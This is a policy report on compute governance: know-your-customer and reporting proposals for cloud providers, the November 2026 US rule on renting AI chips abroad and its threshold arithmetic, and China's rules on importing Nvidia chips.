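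Nvidia could probably afford to lose some buyers put off by location verification, since it kept growing after losing most of its Chinese market. But this will be true only while chips are scarce. If supply catches up with demand, losing even a few large customers over the requirement would cost Nvidia more, and foreign competitors would have more chips to sell them.

The cost to buyers depends on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. Arranging an audit costs about the same for a small site as for a fairly large one, so a university with 64 chips would pay far more per chip than a hyperscaler. An automatic check would cost very little for each additional chip. It could also help some smaller developers, because a start-up in Jakarta with no reputation could show a nervous seller that the chips from its last order were still in Indonesia.

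## Proposals to make cloud providers identify customers and report large training runs

A location check can show where a chip is but not who is using it. The cloud provider renting out the chip usually knows more, because it bills the customer. Researchers and the US government have proposed requiring cloud providers to identify certain customers and report very large training runs to officials. These proposals are modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering.

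### The banking model

The Bank Secrecy Act and later laws require American banks to know their customers. When a company opens an account, the bank asks for identifying details and checks them. It also looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, because a criminal can easily hide behind a firm that exists only on paper. The bank assesses how risky each customer is, investigates risky customers more thoroughly, and watches for transactions that don't fit a customer's business. It reports suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury.

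*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes two problems with the early banking rules. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks also had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers avoided the reports by splitting large sums across several days or accounts. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

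### Counting chip-hours

Egan and Heim would apply similar checks only to customers who use enough compute to train one of the most advanced models. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the most compute a customer could have used. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a 2023 submission to BIS, Heim and Egan estimate that a training run using about 48,000 H100s for 60 days would cost at least $350 million, assuming $5 per chip-hour. Customers normally have to negotiate orders of this size with a provider's sales staff, so the provider would have time to check the customer before training began.

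Egan and Heim suggest warning customers whose use grows gradually when they reach 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

The provider would ask each customer for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and a general description of what the compute is for. It would check these answers against government registers and how the customer used the chips. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding, close ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

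Crossing the 10^26 FLOP threshold is a reason to ask a customer questions, but there may well be an innocent explanation. The customer has not necessarily used that much compute to train a single model, because developers also run many experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run.

Egan and Heim preferred this scheme to a ban on renting chips to Chinese customers, which Congress was discussing in 2023. Renting chips allows more control than exporting them, because the provider can cut off access at any time. They proposed requiring companies on the Entity List to get a licence to rent computing power above the threshold, and monitoring other Chinese customers. They feared that a general ban would push Chinese developers towards domestic chips or foreign cloud providers.

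### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues extended the idea in 2024, proposing that cloud providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers say, and enforce the rules.

Providers already guard their buildings and networks, which protects a customer's model against most opportunistic thieves. These defences would probably not stop hackers working for a government, so Heim and colleagues recommend stricter standards for data centres that can train the most advanced models. Providers also keep billing and maintenance records, which investigators could use after an accident or a crime.

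Verifying a developer's claims takes more work. If a developer says it trained several small models instead of one large one, the provider could check whether the way its chips were used matches that claim. To enforce rules, a provider can close a customer's account, but it can't reliably shut down a single model because it normally doesn't know which model each of the customer's programs is running.

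| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | False documents or shell companies |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Very hard to falsify at one provider |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the job looks like training | Changing the program, which usually makes it less efficient |
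| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | A closer estimate of the compute used | Changing the program, again at a cost |
| Code, data and the model itself | No | What the model is and what it learned from | The provider cannot check without access |

Heim and Egan list several signs that distinguish training from running a finished model. In training, thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals to combine their results. A service with human users tends to be less busy at night, and its chips work in smaller groups.

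Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, it distinguished between AI jobs that used ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial data centre would have. An error rate of 5% could also be too high for reports to a government. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs and five were reportable training runs, wrongly flagging 5% of the others would produce about 50 false alarms.

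None of these methods shows whether a developer has trained on dangerous biological data or run the safety tests it promised. Cloud providers promise not to look at customers' code and data, and some sell confidential computing, which processes data in protected areas of a chip that even the provider can't read. The same hardware might eventually let a customer prove a specific fact, such as which test it ran, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has yet fully validated this for commercial use.

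The idea also depends on the provider being independent of the customer. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. A provider that has invested in a developer, or gets much of its revenue from one, has a reason to check it less carefully. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by the regulator in such cases. These measures would matter a great deal, because five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute.

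### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first American attempt to make companies report large training runs. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from three groups:

- Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report the training, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests.
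- Owners of computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, and network connections above 100 gigabits a second, had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.
- Cloud providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, once the department had written the regulations.

The cluster threshold was so high that a developer could train a reportable model on a cluster that its owner didn't have to report. The threshold of 10^20 operations a second is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speeds, and Heim and Egan's example of a 10^26-operation run needs fewer than half that many. American developers also reported on their own training, and the order gave cloud providers no role in checking their reports.

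In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed regulations for cloud providers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The proposal would require providers to report large training runs and, much more broadly, to identify their customers. The second requirement came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, the day before his first term ended, which aimed to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names.

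The proposal would have required every American company that rents out computing infrastructure, including resellers, to have a written programme for identifying customers. Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. If a customer was a company, these requirements would also have covered anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used.

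Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed similar programmes. If a reseller failed to comply, the American provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. But BIS did not count the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers. The rule also would not have covered an independent foreign company that had bought its own chips, as Megaspeed had, unless it resold American cloud services.

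Under a proposal from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a cloud provider would have had to report each large AI training run and the identity of the customer behind it. BIS left the exact technical threshold to later notices so that it could change it as AI developed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 but did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. In January 2025 Trump revoked Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports and for the duties concerning foreign resellers. The other customer checks rest on an order Trump issued in 2021, so BIS could still finalise them, but as of December 2026 it does not appear to have done so. BIS has since turned to export controls, including one now in force on foreign data centres.

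### Splitting a run among several providers

Even if the rule had taken effect, a customer could have tried to avoid being reported by splitting a training run among several providers, a tactic known as structuring. Suppose each provider must report any customer who uses 10^26 FLOP, and a developer wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The run takes about 84 million H100-hours. If the developer divides these equally among two or more providers, each provider supplies at most 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP and doesn't have to report the developer.

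| Number of providers | FLOP at each | H100-hours at each | Share of the threshold | What each provider would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 84 million | 120% | A reportable customer |
| 2 | 6 × 10^25 | 42 million | 60% | A customer past the 50% warning |
| 3 | 4 × 10^25 | 28 million | 40% | A large customer, but no warning |

With three providers, the developer could rent about 19,500 H100s from each for the same 60 days, but it would need training methods that work across distant sites. It could instead use the providers one after another, renting 58,500 chips from each for 20 days and copying the partly trained model to the next. This would need no special training methods.

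Heim and colleagues recommend measuring how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much it uses in total. A provider would then notice that a customer's 58,500 H100s could pass the threshold in 60 days, even if the customer left after 20. This would not catch a developer who used three providers at once.

To catch that developer, the providers would have to combine their records. They would all have to convert chip-hours into FLOP in the same way and add up each customer's use over several months. They would also have to identify customers by their beneficial owners, since the developer could use a different subsidiary for each contract.

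Cloud providers would also need to start sharing customers' names well below the reporting threshold. Starting at 50% of the threshold would miss a training run split evenly among three providers. If they started at 10%, a developer would need to use at least 13 providers to keep its name from being shared. Computing equal to 10% of the threshold would still cost $35 million at $5 an hour, so most smaller developers would never have their names shared.

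Competition law makes it risky for cloud providers to share information about customers with each other, because they could use it to fix prices or divide up the market. Egan and Heim suggest that providers send the information only to the government. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the names that appear on more than one of their lists without revealing the rest. They note that the American competition authorities have said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to break the law, and they recommend similar guidance for compute.

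Many companies use several cloud providers for ordinary reasons, so a match between providers' customer records would not prove that a customer had split a training run. Officials would have to ask what the customer used each provider's compute for.

Heim and colleagues argue that structuring, or splitting a training run among providers to stay below the reporting threshold, becomes harder as models grow. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have to use more than ten providers to stay below 10^26 at each. Few companies can supply that many chips. This argument works well for runs far above the threshold, but a run only slightly above it could still be split between two providers.

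### Privacy, costs and customers who leave

The proposals differ in how much privacy customers would lose. Egan and Heim's scheme would use billing records and ask for personal details only from a few very large customers, nearly all of them companies. The 2024 proposal would have collected details from every customer, including Americans, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign until it has identified them.

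Reporting European customers to the US government could also conflict with EU privacy law. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report an allied country's customers to that country's own government, which would share some of the information with the US government. This would be easier for allies to accept, but it would be slower and would depend on each government's cooperation.

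The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that its proposed rule would affect 25 to 1,837 companies and cost them a total of $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The upper figures apply only if every American telecommunications reseller also sells cloud services, which BIS considered unlikely.

Providers with fewer new foreign accounts would spend more per account to comply. On BIS's lower assumptions, a provider would spend about $17,800 in the first year on reading the rule, designing a programme, updating it and certifying it to the government. Checking each new foreign account would take 20 minutes and cost $39. In total, a provider with 100 such accounts would spend about $217 on each, and one with 10,000 would spend about $41. These figures exclude work on resellers and training reports.

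BIS considered exempting small providers but decided not to, because hackers could move to them. It proposed letting American resellers adopt their supplier's programme, and letting providers with good security apply for an exemption. These measures would have reduced the disadvantage for small companies, though applying for an exemption also takes time and legal advice.

Heim and Egan respond to concerns about costs by arguing that a threshold of 10^26 operations affects only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars. A university group that ran 64 H100s continuously for a year would use less than 1% of the 70 million chip-hours needed to reach that threshold. The threshold exempts most smaller developers for now, but it would exempt fewer if regulators lowered it to keep up with more efficient training.

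Some customers might move to providers in countries with fewer rules. Heim and Egan think this would be slow at first, because American companies dominate the cloud market and some customers need data centres nearby or must keep their data in a particular country. They accept that the United States could lose business and oversight in the long run if it acted alone. They would start by seeking agreement with countries that have many data centres, such as Britain, Japan and Singapore.

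The United States could also make chip exports depend on customer checks, as the January 2026 rule on sales to China already does for individual buyers. This approach would have less effect on providers that use Chinese chips, and it might encourage other countries to buy those chips.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the latest American agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Federal agencies now call AI in general "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

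The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Nvidia supplies most of the industry's chips, and Google and SpaceX rent out computing power. But the reported commitments concern how each company manages its own AI and do not include identifying cloud customers, reporting their training runs or checking who buys chips. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, did not sign. Together they have 45% of the cloud market, compared with 19% for Google and SpaceX.

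Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the administration was considering whether to make the accord legally binding. A binding version would regulate Nvidia and Google as AI developers, but would leave their sales and rentals to export controls unless the government also added duties towards customers.

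## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad

The American proposals on customer checks would have let cloud providers keep serving most customers after identifying them. In November 2026, BIS introduced a stricter rule for computing power rented to Chinese companies. Since 19 November, anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad has needed an export licence if they know the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to five more countries.

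### How a company could rent a chip it could not buy

Since 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a US licence to buy an H100 anywhere in the world, but it did not need one to rent the chip. For example, a Malaysian company could buy 2,000 H100s, install them in the southern state of Johor and rent them all to an AI developer in Beijing. No step normally required a licence, because the buyer was Malaysian, the chips stayed in Malaysia and the developer only used them over the internet.

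The gap came from how BIS had interpreted its own rules. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed this in 2014. It similarly held that foreigners could remotely use software on American servers as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

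Cloud computing was a small business in 2009, and nobody was training large language models. By 2026, giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. When BIS announced the rule, it gave no figure for the amount of computing involved (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026).

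### A licence attached to the chip

In law, the new rule still regulates the movement of chips, although some news reports describe it as treating remote access as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates a new end-use control. A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in other export rules. BIS will judge applications case by case.

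The control also applies if the data centre changes its customers later. US export law counts a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. If a data centre in Jakarta bought chips to serve Indonesian banks and signed a large Chinese customer two years later, it would need its own licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the licence requirement applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale.

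The control also applies to chips built into foreign products. Export rules normally do not cover foreign-made goods with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot rely on this allowance here.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But they can run on the same chips as language models, and many Chinese internet companies use both. A cloud provider normally cannot see its customers' code, so it may have to rely on what they say they are running.

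BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments and considers changes. The main dates are:

- 19 November 2026: the rule takes effect.
- 21 December 2026: the last day for shipments already on their way to arrive under the old rules, if they meet certain conditions.
- 19 January 2027: public comments close.
- 17 February 2027: the 90-day deadline for data centres that already served large Chinese customers to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions".

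### What the threshold means in chips and training time

A volume of computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved. The equivalent number of chips is:

number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
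| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| A newer chip with a TPP of 40,000 | 40,000 | 300 |

Nvidia sells many of its newest chips in racks of 72. If each chip has a TPP of 40,000, four racks have a combined TPP of 11.5 million, just below the threshold, and five have 14.4 million.

Training one of the largest models with this much computing power would be very slow. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the size at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would take 758 H100s:

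10^25 ÷ (758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 33 million seconds ≈ 386 days

Under this limit, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. The limit is therefore far stricter than the reporting threshold Egan and Heim proposed for cloud providers, which a customer would reach in 60 days with about 48,000 H100s.

But smaller training runs would still be practical. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million units of TPP, so renting that cluster today would require a licence. DeepSeek reported that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so the same run would take about five months on 758 H800s. A Chinese developer willing to wait that long could rent enough chips to train a similar model without anyone needing a licence under this control, and better algorithms will shorten the wait.

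Because TPP measures speed, the threshold also doesn't depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A company that rented 2,000 H100s for a weekend would exceed it, but one that rented 700 for three years would not, even though it could do about 190 times as much computation (about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP). Earlier proposals based customer checks on chip-hours, which would have covered the second company but not the first.

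Running a finished model takes fewer chips than training one. If each copy of a large model needs around 36 H100s, a customer could run about 20 copies at once without reaching the threshold. BIS says it wants to restrict both training and running advanced models, but the threshold restricts training much more.

### Linked sites and several customers

The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, because a customer could otherwise try to stay below the threshold by renting chips at several sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company with three connected data centres in Johor would have to count them together.

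This works well for a single operator, but less well if a customer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Together, the 7,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 42 days if the customer could keep them working efficiently across ten sites, which newer training methods make easier. The customer's software might count as a link, but each operator would see only an order below the threshold and might have no reason to know about the other nine.

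It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them together. BIS's explanation of the rule supports either reading, because one passage refers to computing power provided to "an entity" and others refer to "companies". The two law firms also differ, with Wiley writing of an entity and Morrison Foerster of companies. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest, and recommends that the industry send BIS comments on how the total is calculated.

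If four Chinese start-ups each rent 200 H100s in the same data centre, each uses about 3.2 million units, well below the threshold, but together they use 12.7 million. The operator needs no licence if the threshold applies to each customer separately, but it does need one if the threshold applies to their combined use. In that case, the fourth start-up may be unable to rent chips because of what the other three are using. Until BIS settles the question, a cautious operator will have to add up the use of all its covered customers. That makes small Chinese developers less attractive as customers, even though none of them could train a leading model with 200 chips.

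### Licences for five more countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

This requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The exporter must file reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). American companies still need a licence if they rent too much computing power to Chinese customers.

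The examples below show how the two requirements fit together. They assume that the provider has no other Chinese customers.

| Example | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft imports chips into Malaysia to serve Malaysian companies | No, but the exporter must report | American headquarters |
| A Malaysian cloud provider imports 64 H100s for the same purpose | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
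| Microsoft imports chips into Malaysia to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Yes | More than 12 million units for a covered customer |
| A Japanese provider buys chips to rent 2,000 H100s to the same developer | Yes | The end-use control applies in every country |
| A Japanese provider buys chips to rent 500 H100s to the same developer | No | Below the threshold |

The exemption could give Microsoft a large advantage over a local provider competing for the same customers in Kuala Lumpur. Microsoft can install new chips as soon as they arrive, while the local provider has to apply to BIS, wait and perhaps accept conditions, without knowing whether it will get approval. Customers who need computing power by a certain date have good reason to choose Microsoft, and banks have good reason to charge the local provider more for a loan. Smaller American providers, such as CoreWeave, get the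 same exemption as the hyperscalers.

A start-up in Jakarta can still rent chips, since the rule does not restrict Indonesian customers. But if local providers cannot expand, the start-up will have fewer companies to choose from and less power to negotiate. A university that wants to own its chips will need a licence even for a small order. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS rescinded at the same time, would have let the university import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The new exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, regardless of how many chips it orders.

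The rule also affects chip designers. Factories must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer can show otherwise or BIS has approved the designer. BIS has now given designers based in countries that need a licence fewer ways to overcome this presumption. A small company in Singapore that designs an advanced processor for a purpose other than AI may therefore find it harder to get the chip made.

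### Halted shipments and stalled loans

Investors reacted as soon as BIS released the text. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company that investors associate with data centres, fell by as much as 19.35% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

Nvidia then told Dell and Super Micro to hold deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the *Financial Times* reported. An executive at a cloud provider complained in the report that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). The reported halt went further than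 the rule, which allows sales to American companies in those countries and lets others apply for licences, but a supplier that can sell every chip elsewhere loses little by waiting.

The effects have spread to companies that had already built data centres. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, relays reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put related loans on hold. A sale within one of the five countries needs a licence unless the buyer is American. American companies may therefore be the easiest buyers for local operators in a hurry to sell, which would concentrate chip ownership further.

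SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). For comparison, businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud services in the third quarter of 2026. But large AI contracts often run for several years, so the loss in any one quarter would be much smaller than the total. The delayed business may also return if BIS grants licences quickly.

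Some of the disruption began before BIS released the rule on 16 November. On 13 November, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers had already halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia. They were worried about smuggling investigations and expected new controls. This makes it hard to tell how much of the later damage the rule caused.

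SemiAnalysis also suggests that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them abroad. The threshold would make this sensible, because running separate copies of a model at many small sites is easier than training one model across them.

### Reactions in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that data centre and cloud investment totalled 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, and that the projects most at risk are those that depend on demand from Chinese AI companies.

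On 18 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the country's operators should comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they applied to data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The government planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once it received official word of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

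On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position is almost the reverse of the rule, which exempts American companies from the Malaysian licence requirement and applies it to everyone else. Malaysia can let a Chinese company build a data centre in Johor, but it cannot make Nvidia supply the chips. A project could avoid this problem by using Chinese chips if it could get enough of them.

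Singapore's government said it was reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). BIS has warned that it will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The rule makes several claims about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Whether BIS could penalise companies for past conduct under contracts they signed with Chinese customers before November 2026 depends partly on whether the claims are correct.

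The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 are the companies' best defence. Parekh argues that most of what the *Wall Street Journal* described was a system the US government had chosen for good reasons. But the opinions concerned providing computing power as a service, not selling the chips. In explaining the new rule, BIS described the existing licence requirement as covering chips exported "for" companies with a Chinese parent. If an operator bought chips solely to meet one Chinese customer's order, officials might argue that the chips were exported for that customer. BIS also warned in May 2025 that sellers might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud provider would train models for Chinese military or intelligence users, or for weapons of mass destruction.

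An ordinary commercial rental, in a data centre with many customers, looks much safer. BIS has given these operators 90 days to apply for licences and threatened restrictions if they don't, which suggests that it mainly wants to change what they do next.

### Who wrote the rule, and whether BIS can enforce it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This does not make the rule invalid, but BIS has to answer companies' questions about a text that other officials drafted, such as how to count customers, which the rule leaves ambiguous.

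BIS also skipped the usual step of asking for comments before a rule takes effect. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That Act exempts export rules from most of the ordinary requirements for making regulations, and from the usual route for challenging them in court. A company that thinks BIS has exceeded its powers would therefore struggle to challenge the rule in court.

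The rule may be harder to enforce than to defend. BIS expects data centres to check whether their customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners, which is close to the know-your-customer duty it proposed in 2024 but never finalised. A Chinese developer could rent through a company registered in Dubai, or through a reseller that combines many customers' orders. BIS would then have to find out who was using chips in another country, when it already struggles to check where chips are. It will also have many more applications to review. It expected the January rule on sales to China to add about 100 a year, while Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects.

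Closing the legal route may also increase demand for smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure includes the power used by whole data centres, about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, it equals roughly a million H100s. That is far above the Center for a New American Security's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, even allowing for the longer period that the first estimate covers.

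Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap could have an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them first, and the category includes ordinary servers. The prices are more suspicious. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of machines with AI chips. These statistics support the claim that smuggling is substantial, but they do not establish a total of 1.5 gigawatts.

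### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule still applies only when a chip is exported or when its use or user changes abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from China. American investigators could easily reach such a company, but it would not need an export licence.

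The Remote Access Security Act would remove this limitation. It would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the 2018 Act, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, wherever the chips were and whenever they were bought. The new Act would also settle most doubts about BIS's authority, because a clear power from Congress would replace the reasoning of the 2009 opinion.

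This would considerably extend export control. BIS could regulate an ordinary service that American cloud providers sell to foreigners, and providers would have to trust BIS to set sensible thresholds. The change could also push Chinese developers towards domestic chips or foreign providers, as Egan and Heim feared a general ban would.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 4 December, when SemiAnalysis still listed it as pending legislation. News reports named three chip export measures in the defence bill released on 8 December, and the Act was not among them. But that bill would also deal with remote access, according to Faisal, so Congress may put part of the November rule into law without passing the Act.

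## China's measures on chips and computing power

The Chinese government regulates the same suppliers as the US government, and a Chinese company that wants Nvidia's H200 now needs permission from both. China wants its AI developers to have fast chips now, and it also wants customers for its own chip makers. These aims conflict in the short run because the fastest chips the developers can get are Nvidia's, and many buyers prefer them. China has limited imports of these chips while publicly objecting to the American controls. Its foreign ministry accused the United States in November 2026 of "overstretching" the concept of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

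### Permission to buy Nvidia chips

Officials usually give companies guidance on buying chips privately, so most of what is known about it comes from news reports with unnamed sources. In 2025 they discouraged large technology companies from buying Nvidia's advanced chips, citing security. They relaxed this guidance in July 2026 and told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

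According to the Korean news report *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (Kwon, 2026), the companies could use these chips only for training and had to run finished models on Chinese chips. This split matches the strengths of Chinese chips, which Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* found competitive for running models but not for training them. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

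By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but China required most of them to stay outside the mainland. Regulators suggested keeping them in Hong Kong, which has too few data centres and too little spare electricity for that many chips, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, but one of 10^26 would take nearly ten months.

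The companies named in these reports are among China's largest or best-known developers. A start-up would find it harder to persuade the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, that it should get a share of a small quota.

### Chinese chips in state-funded data centres

In autumn 2025, regulators told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The Reuters article *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that most Chinese data centres had received some state money, so the guidance could affect many private companies. At least one had already suspended a project that was to use Nvidia chips. Reuters' sources did not know whether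 the guidance applied nationwide.

In June 2026, China's planning commission was drafting a national programme to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on AI data centres, Constantin (2026) reported in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the chips.

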